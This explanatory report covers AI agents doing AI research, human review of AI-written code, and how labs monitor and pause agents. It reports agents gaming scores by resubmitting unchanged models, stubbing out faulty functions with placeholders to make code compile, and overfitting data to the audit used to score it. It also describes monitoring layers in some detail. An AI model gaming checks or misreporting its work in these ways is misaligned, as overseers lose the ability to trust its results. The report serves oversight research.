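Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

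Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real training speed-ups, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains frontier models. The comparison between models is more reliable, since they all did the same task. That task is also about as well suited to an agent as a task could be, because every attempt quickly produces a number, a bad idea wastes little time, and the work doesn't require judging whether speed is the right thing to improve.

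Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with weak supervisors was closer to real research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem is a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. It also has a score, the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

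The student is the strong model, and its best possible score is what it reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the student's best possible score was 80%, the two human researchers, who recovered 23% of the gap, would bring the student to about 65%, and the agents, who recovered 97%, would bring it to just over 79%.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the two researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work. The agents needed five further days and cost about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had a work environment, a deliberately vague starting direction, and access to a shared forum and a server that scored their attempts.

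The agents worked for 800 hours. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, so the agents had about seven times as long. The experiment therefore didn't compare the quality of individual ideas, though the result is no less useful to a laboratory, because agent hours cost only about $22 each. People had also set the problem and the rubric. The models were small, with 4 billion weights in the student and half a billion in the teacher, which may help explain the poor transfer to full-sized models. A method can earn a high score by suiting one pair of models, and the agents couldn't detect this from the score.

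### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner dealt with this weakness more carefully in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, train a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and post the result where the other agents could see it.

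Each method's score came from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the scoring program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved, as a fraction from 0 to 1. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the *k*th root of the product of *k* values. If a method achieved 0.6 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.4 but the geometric mean would be 0, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing only the easy part of a problem. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

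For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the result did not generalise, so the people who assembled several different benchmarks for each failure deserve much of the credit.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer one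 would let the researchers revise their ideas too, or compare those ideas with the first method each agent proposed.

More surprisingly, the 30 runs that Chen and colleagues started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 they started without one. They conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on this kind of problem. But the agents without a human idea had still read the survey of human research, and they relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one known approach. Agents that started from a human idea could also drop it if something else worked better. The starting point probably doesn't matter much when an agent can make this many attempts, but it would matter more if each attempt took a month and the laboratory could pay for only three.

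In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. That score is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised its data for that same audit, and a company has to worry about many more than ten failures.

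All of this work depended on people already knowing what was wrong with the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if a failure is new or very rare, there may be no benchmark for it, which leaves the agents with no score to improve. There was no benchmark for OpenAI's goblins either until somebody decided to count them.

### Anthropic's test of the next step

Most research decisions are smaller than choosing a problem. For example, a researcher who sees an odd result has to decide what to look at next. Anthropic built a test of this skill from the 129 wrong turns mentioned earlier.

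Several models saw the work up to the point where the researcher went off course, and each proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It chose the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge chose the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

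Both results depend heavily on how Anthropic selected the moments. Suppose two people each roll a die many times, and we look only at the rounds in which the first player rolled a one or a two. The second player rolls higher in 75% of those rounds, but in only about 8% of the rounds in which the first player rolled a five or a six. The players are equally good, so the selection produces the whole difference. The 64% therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, nor does the 20% show that the models choose worse. Anthropic itself says that the 129 moments don't allow a like-for-like comparison of models and people.

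As a rough way to combine the two sets, if a fraction *w* of a researcher's decisions were wrong turns and the rest were strong, the model would win 0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*) of all comparisons. This reaches one half when *w* is about 0.68, so researchers would have to go wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions before the model came out ahead. The real figure could be quite different, because many decisions are neither very good nor very bad, and the 20% isn't a separate result for Mythos Preview. But the calculation suggests that a laboratory would do worse if it replaced all its researchers' choices with the model's. Asking the model for a second opinion when an investigation is stuck looks much more promising.

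The result is also affected by hindsight, because the judge knew how the researcher's step had turned out, while nobody had tried the model's step. A suggestion that only sounded sensible could therefore beat a step that had failed, and even a very good suggestion would have difficulty beating one that had worked. The 127 strong moments were included to check whether the judge was biased. They rule out a judge that always prefers Claude's answers, but the judge could still have a milder preference.

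The rise from 51% to 64%, about 17 more wins out of 129, is the most informative part because it compares models on the same moments. If the two results came from separate samples, the rise would be roughly twice the standard error of the difference, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The test also leaves out a difficult part of the job, because Anthropic had already found the points where an investigation was about to go wrong. An agent working alone has to notice these points itself and be willing to abandon what it has done.

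### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole projects. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the main question from a paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote that paper to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers know the question better than almost anyone.

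They did this with two papers. The research question in the first was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. In the second, it was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, further credits for chips, and full internet access.

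The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with their machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the software that ran the agents, to give them an extra day, and to ask for a rewrite because the papers were hard to read. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

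The authors rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them too quickly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper claiming that the kind of signal it was looking for didn't exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the reasoning "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

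The agents had received similar criticism before they finished. Each could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. For the paper on tables, the reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't prove the general claim. The agents responded by qualifying and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments. The AI reviews also mixed the most serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

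The AI reviewer's rejection of both papers doesn't show that it could steer the agents if they listened to it. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues would also need to show it some good papers to find out whether it can tell them from bad ones.

A second attempt at the question about tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had much the same outcome. The agent did find a realistic dataset, a clear improvement, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

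Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the weak negative claims. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They also published the reviews and survey responses so that others can check their interpretation. Still, the reviewers' specific complaints are hard to explain as bias, especially since the AI reviewer made many of the same ones.

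In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the same experiment, the team reports spending more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs to find out why the agents failed. A laboratory with thousands of agents couldn't do this for every disappointing project.

### What a failed experiment proves

A researcher Owen interviewed in 2024 had anticipated part of this problem. The researcher asked how to tell, when an agent implements a new model design and reports that it failed, whether the design doesn't work or the agent made a mistake.

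Suppose a fraction *p* of ideas are good, and an agent's experiment reveals a good idea with probability *r*. The experiment may miss one because of a bug, too little data or an unsuitable test. If bad ideas always fail, the chance that an idea is good after it has failed once is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

If one idea in five is good, the results look like this:

| Chance that the experiment reveals a good idea | Chance that a failed idea was good | Chance that six failed ideas include a good one |
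|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 7% |
| 80% | 5% | 25% |
| 50% | 11% | 51% |
| 20% | 17% | 67% |

If an idea has a 20% chance of being good and an experiment detects good ideas only 20% of the time, a negative result lowers the idea's chance to 17%. The researcher has learned almost nothing. An agent that rejects six ideas on such evidence has probably discarded at least one good one. These figures are invented, but they show why a quick series of negative results, like the one in the project on tables, can do more harm than a single slow experiment. Nobody will notice that a good idea was lost unless a person or another agent tries it again.

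Agents can be too credulous as well as too skeptical. They proposed 1,601 methods for the ten alignment failures, and Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of these as cheating. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that random variation would give it a higher score.

Repeating an experiment exposes this kind of luck, but many research results have no quick check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research includes important tasks with no clear standard of success, and that people often can't supervise them well. Agents could then produce a convincing body of work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent intends harm. The developers would wrongly conclude that their next model was safe. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that benchmarks can measure, so their experiments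 don't contradict this argument.

### Will people keep the advantage?

OpenAI's researchers mostly think they still have better judgement than their agents. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they consider themselves better at choosing promising directions and at assessing code, data and scientific writing. Infobae reports that some of them find the agents lacking in "research taste" and complain of "AI slop", low-quality output that people have to review closely before anyone builds on it at a larger scale. TechRadar also mentions weak experiment planning. Yet 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred working with the newest model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. They evidently value agents highly for carrying out work, even if they doubt the agents' taste.

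These opinions fit the other evidence, though people aren't neutral when they rate their own judgement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has a similar view. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he says that AI can do in a weekend experiments that used to take him a week of coding, but that he wouldn't let it "design the whole thing". His trust in AI has grown quickly, since a year earlier he hadn't even used autocomplete.

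The best reason to expect a lasting human advantage is that good judgement is hard to train. The essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) points out that feedback on whether a research idea was good is rare and often comes long after the idea. A model learning to code can get a test result in seconds. The agents working on alignment failures got a result after about half an hour of training, so they could try some 150 methods. If each test took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to try that many. Chen and colleagues expect slow feedback to become a problem in their field, because some failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time.

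The same essay still predicts that laboratories will try reinforcement learning on the whole process, from idea to code to experiment to result. Slow feedback makes this expensive but not impossible. Laboratories also have records of their researchers' decisions and the results, and Anthropic's next-step test shows how to turn such records into training tasks. However, a model trained on that test could learn to propose steps that sound good to the judge, because nobody finds out whether the steps work.

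Anthropic suspects that research taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. It also argues that large breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The comparison with jokes is weak evidence, because people have written many jokes and explanations of them, while most failed research ideas never appear in print. The point about incremental progress is stronger. If most progress needs little taste, agents could contribute a lot without it, though this gives no reason to expect that they will acquire it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on the open-ended research they tested.

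Anthropic also takes seriously the possibility that more computing power and data won't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case further progress would need a new idea. One OpenAI pre-training researcher thinks they are still better than AI at knowing which ideas deserve attention, but isn't at all sure that this will last.

The evidence so far suggests that humans have an advantage, but not that it will last. The shadow evaluations cover particular models in mid-2026 and can't show whether later ones will do better. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat them with more papers and newer models. If the models' engineering kept improving while expert reviewers kept rejecting the papers for the same reasons, that would be good evidence that judgement doesn't automatically improve with other abilities. The improvement on the next-step test suggests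 that it does, though only for decisions within a single session.

Even if models became better at predicting which experiments will work, people would still need to make some choices that aren't predictions. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only when the model's score on a capability benchmark fell clearly below its original level, so a method that caused a small loss could pass. Someone had to decide how much ability a developer should give up for a more honest model. An agent can measure the loss in ability and the gain in honesty, but those measurements don't determine how much loss is acceptable.

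## Human code review: how much people can read and what they still understand

People rely on measurements to decide how much of a model's ability to give up for honesty, and agents now write much of the code that produces those measurements. Teams usually check that code does what they intended through code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it merges into the shared codebase. Review also spreads knowledge, because afterwards at least two people know what changed and why. Review does neither job well if code arrives faster than anyone can read it.

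### Where a code change waits

Suppose the agent looking after the overnight training run discovers that the program doesn't restore its position in the data after a crash, and writes a fix. It opens a pull request, which is a proposed change with a short explanation. Software then builds the program and runs its tests. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. All this might take half an hour, even at three in the morning.

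The pull request then waits for an engineer, who has to finish what she is doing, remember how the surrounding code works, and read the change. If she asks for a correction, the agent may make it within minutes, but the pull request goes back into her queue.

Even a small shortage of reviewing time leads to long waits. If a team can review 20 pull requests a day and 22 arrive, the backlog grows by two a day. After 20 working days it reaches 40, and a new pull request waits two days for review. The wait keeps growing until the team reviews faster, receives fewer changes, or accepts some without reading them.

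If *L* lines of code arrive each day, and an engineer reads a fraction *f* of them at *v* lines an hour, review takes *fL* / *v* hours. Anthropic reports that the amount of code from its typical engineer has risen eightfold since 2024. With that increase, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day on review would need eight. If she has only two hours, she can read a quarter of the code at her old speed, or half of it twice as fast. A reviewer has to read a line whether or not it's useful, so lines of code can measure the work of reviewing even though they are a poor measure of useful work.

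In June, Anthropic wrote that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it, and The Next Web reported that this had already happened. But managers can remove the bottleneck at any time by asking people to read less of the code.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence of what companies do under this pressure comes from a mid-sized business software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

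| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share that merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI probably doesn't explain all of this. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

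The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A short, correct change may not need a comment, but it would be surprising if that were true of all the extra changes. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed probably grew much faster than their share of the total. If that share rose from 11% in early 2025 to 32% by April 2026 while the total tripled, the number rose about ninefold.

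None of this led to an obvious drop in quality. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These results are evidence against the view that less reading quickly causes visible damage.

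But these measures would miss several kinds of damage. The merge rate means less once approval is easier to get. The revert share can fall while the number of bad changes rises. If 10 of 1,000 pull requests are reverts in one month and 20 of 3,100 are in another, the share drops from 1% to 0.65%, even though developers undid twice as many changes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault, and training code that gives short replies too much weight doesn't prompt customer complaints the way a broken button does.

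Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites worse figures, from the company Faros AI, on 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request rose by 243%, and the median review took more than five times as long. Faros AI is a vendor, and teams that use AI heavily may differ in other ways, so its figures don't overturn the finding by He and colleagues, but they are a reason to count incidents as well as reverts.

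When people at the company did review pull requests labelled as AI-written, those pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much and how thoroughly people review, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more.

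### Fewer comments per line in AI projects

The company that He and colleagues studied sells software to businesses and doesn't build frontier models. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied work closer to model-building: the public code of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

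People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. People reviewed less than 30% of pull requests from 42 accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 in a quarter, down from about half in early 2024. The drop was smaller, to about 40%, among projects that stayed active throughout.

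Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate was 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for other pull requests. Some of the latter probably involved AI too, since Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only when it left traces.

The increase in code is a simpler explanation for the drop in comments per line than careless reviewing. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. If reviewers had written exactly as many comments as before, the rate per line would have fallen to 1/2.83, or 35%, of its earlier level. Reviewers may be working as hard as ever, even though each line gets about a third to a half of the discussion it used to get.

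Reviewers may also be focusing on the wrong contributors. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI help were closed without an explicit review. Among these, pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for pull requests written without AI. Contributors who don't know the code well are the most likely to miss an agent's misunderstanding, so careful review is most useful for their pull requests.

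### What AI reviewers and tests miss

An AI reviewer can look at every line of code even when people can't. Anthropic tried its own reviewer on old changes and estimated that it would have stopped about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, because everyone who checked the code at the time had missed those bugs.

The result may not carry over to code that agents write. Anthropic presents it as Claude catching mistakes that excellent engineers had missed, so people had presumably written most of that code. Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in code that Claude wrote, because the author and the reviewer can overlook the same things. Unlike silent training faults, the bugs had also caused incidents that people noticed. An AI reviewer that raises many false alarms takes up engineers' time, because somebody has to read them.

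Tests that people wrote independently don't share a model's blind spots, but a good reviewer would apply a higher standard than passing them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the difference using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects with tests that mark each solution right or wrong. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they had to accept it or say what was wrong.

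Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the same projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by that figure, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

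Some rejected changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. A company that merged every change that passed the tests would accept all of these. Even the stylistic faults would matter later, because verbose code takes longer to review and reviewers are already short of time.

METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, with no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a change after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but roughly equal by June 2026. If they are right, a repeat of the study with current models would find a smaller gap. However, opinions inside the company that makes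 the model are weaker evidence than blind reviews.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write a test to check one particular change, so it may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked. An agent loses some time when a test wrongly rejects its change, but a wrongly accepted change stays in the codebase until somebody finds it.

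### The port of Bun

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. It contained 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, and memory errors kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such errors before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating the whole codebase in 11 days in May 2026, as the only engineer supervising about 64 copies of Claude at a time. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The model usage would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

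The finished change added just over a million lines. Someone reading 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need more than 300 days to get through it. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which is over three hours of reading at that speed. Sumner therefore had to build confidence in the code in other ways:

1. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide, which Sumner read.
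2. One copy of Claude translated a file. Two others, which hadn't seen its reasoning, looked for ways in which the translation was wrong, and another made the corrections.
3. Agents fixed about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported.
4. Agents worked through the failures in Bun's existing tests. These were in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the old version and the new one. On one version of Linux, there were more than 60,000 tests making nearly 1.4 million individual checks.
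5. Sumner merged the change when every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

He also read a lot of the code himself, comparing the two languages side by side, and watched what the agents produced. When he asked them to make the code compile, they began replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions so that the reviewing agents would reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround. An engineer who notices such a pattern and corrects the process can prevent hundreds of faults without reading each one.

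The port seems to have gone well. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version since June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed a change apart from a faster start on Linux. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that the new code was in use by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the Claude Code program. The new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Sumner works for Anthropic and used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he isn't a neutral source, but he also published the port's mistakes.

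By July, the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. In one case, a line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig ran the line in every build, but Rust removes this kind of check from the builds that users get. Those builds never added the file to the list, which sometimes broke a feature that updates web pages during development, while debugging builds still worked.

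Another fault lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Only a test on an enormous project would catch this, but some users had projects that large. An agent had left a placeholder of 64 where the original code would have used 2,048, and a comment just above it marked the number as temporary. An engineer who read that line would probably have asked what the final value should be. The tests passed, and the AI reviewers evidently let the number through.

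Porting also suits this kind of review unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, thousands of tests already existed, and agents could compare every file with its original. Sumner argues that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code, because the structure is the same. A team writing a new training method has no old program to compare it with and no engineer who already knows how it works. *You can't iterate to trustworthy AI code without…*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that repeatedly correcting generated code based on its results isn't enough if nobody understands the code. The port is partly a counterexample, since Sumner couldn't have read all of it, but he and his colleagues did understand the program it copied.

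### Whether reviewers still understand the system

Some people at the laboratories say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has produced. By his account, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These are individual remarks, so they don't show how common the experience is.

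In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that more automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people lose abilities they no longer use. An operator who only watches a machine gets little practice in running it, yet has to take over when it fails. The cases left to the operator also tend to be difficult, because the machine handles the routine ones.

Debugging a training run could go the same way. When Claude traced the mass crash at Anthropic to a single flag, it saved the engineer in charge two or three days of work. Doing that work herself would have taught her more about how those jobs start, which settings they read and how they fail. If Claude can't solve the next crash, she will have to investigate a harder fault with less experience.

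A related problem is automation bias, in which people accept what an automated system tells them without checking it enough. Even diligent reviewers can fall into it. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each change and finds a serious fault in one out of 50. She reads for nearly 17 hours per fault. If the agents improve until only one change in 500 has a serious fault, that rises to about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Few people can stay alert for that long without finding anything. The remaining faults may also be subtle ones that she would miss if she skimmed.

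How much people check depends partly on whether they expect to answer for the result. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. But naming the reviewer on an approval may not create much accountability if nobody ever asks her to explain it.

The most relevant experiment on skills is a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026) at Anthropic, which tested how using AI affected what developers learned when working with an unfamiliar programming library. As Bodkin and colleagues report, AI use impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them significantly more efficient. Reviewers of AI-written code depend on these abilities. Because the trial was randomised, the difference is unlikely to come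 from weaker developers choosing to use AI more.

The trial shows that AI can interfere with learning something new, but not that an engineer with ten years of experience forgets how to debug. It also couldn't show whether people adapt or get worse over years of working with agents. Outside software, Kosmyna and others (2025) found that people who relied on language models to write essays remembered less of their essays and felt less ownership of them, but writing an essay is quite different from supervising a training run.

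Studies without random assignment are even harder to interpret. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot analysis in which students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they couldn't. But the exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap could have arisen without AI. A laboratory comparing its engineers' work with and without agents would have the same problem unless it assigned the conditions at random.

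### Using AI to restore understanding

Agents can also help people understand code. An engineer can ask an agent to trace where a number comes from, draw a diagram of the program, or explain the same function several times. Even before agents, most engineers working in a codebase of several million lines knew their own part and relied on colleagues for the rest, and some of those colleagues had left. If an agent explains an abandoned module well, the team may understand more of the code than it did before.

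Some evidence supports this. Bodkin and colleagues point to work by Saunders and others (2022), who used AI-written critiques to help people review a model's output. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and others (2026), in which developers took over code that someone else had written with AI help. The experiment found no sign that this code was harder to maintain. That result is encouraging for teams whose engineers still help write the code, but it is weaker evidence about code that an agent wrote overnight and nobody read.

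An agent can misunderstand what the team wanted, and its explanation of the code will then repeat the mistake. If it wrongly treats the mean of the batch means as the correct loss, it will explain the faulty calculation clearly and confidently, and the engineer may think she understands it. To guard against this, she could predict the code's behavior before asking for an explanation. For example, she could write down what the loss should be for two batches of different lengths, or what should happen to the step count after a restart, and then run the code. If the result differs from her prediction, she has quickly learned that either she or the code is wrong.

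Bodkin and colleagues want laboratories to test understanding more formally, through what they call comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to the training recipe, studies it, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. They have perhaps 90 minutes to explain the design, the reasons for it and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer. For every important aspect, at least one of them must give an adequate answer. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field can't yet do that. If the team fails, the laboratory pauses any release that depends on the work until someone understands it.

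Auditors don't need to examine every project. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so auditors would have to look for warning signs, such as large changes that drew no comments. Engineers who knew an audit was possible might also try harder to understand what they approve, as the 1996 experiments on accountability suggest.

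No laboratory has tried such audits yet. Few people know enough to act as auditors, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to lower the standard. Passing an audit also wouldn't prove that the code is right, because a team can understand a design thoroughly and still be mistaken about it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which a failed audit doesn't stop any work. The pilot would at least show how often the people responsible for a change can explain it, which the number of approvals doesn't show.

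## Monitoring thousands of agents and stopping them

Code review and comprehension audits examine an agent's finished work. An agent repairing a training run overnight also runs commands, opens files and starts jobs on expensive chips, and most of this never appears in a pull request. An engineer could watch one such agent, but according to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. At that scale, software does nearly all the monitoring, and people review only what it flags.

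### From an agent's action to a person

Suppose the overnight agent tries to delete old checkpoints to make room for new ones. At Anthropic, a monitor would check this action before it took effect, usually within seconds, and could block it. This kind of check works best when a single action is clearly wrong, such as deleting the only checkpoint from before a fault.

Other damage builds up through steps that look reasonable one at a time. If the agent lowers the learning rate by 20% whenever the loss jumps, an engineer might approve each one. After ten reductions, the rate is about a tenth of what the team chose, and the model learns very slowly. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough for models that work by themselves for hours, days or weeks.

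Companies therefore also review transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did. Anthropic's second monitoring system does this after the agent has acted. It can reveal a problem that develops gradually or involves several agents, but it can't bring back a deleted checkpoint.

OpenAI checks its agents in four layers, described in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*.

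1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI makes them very sensitive and accepts the false alarms.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened from the full record, and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.
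4. For sensitive work, another automated step compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it alerts a person.

The reviewing model checks frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex sessions at the end of each turn, without using the probes first.

People who receive an alert need to know what to do if they aren't sure it is real. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target for the monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

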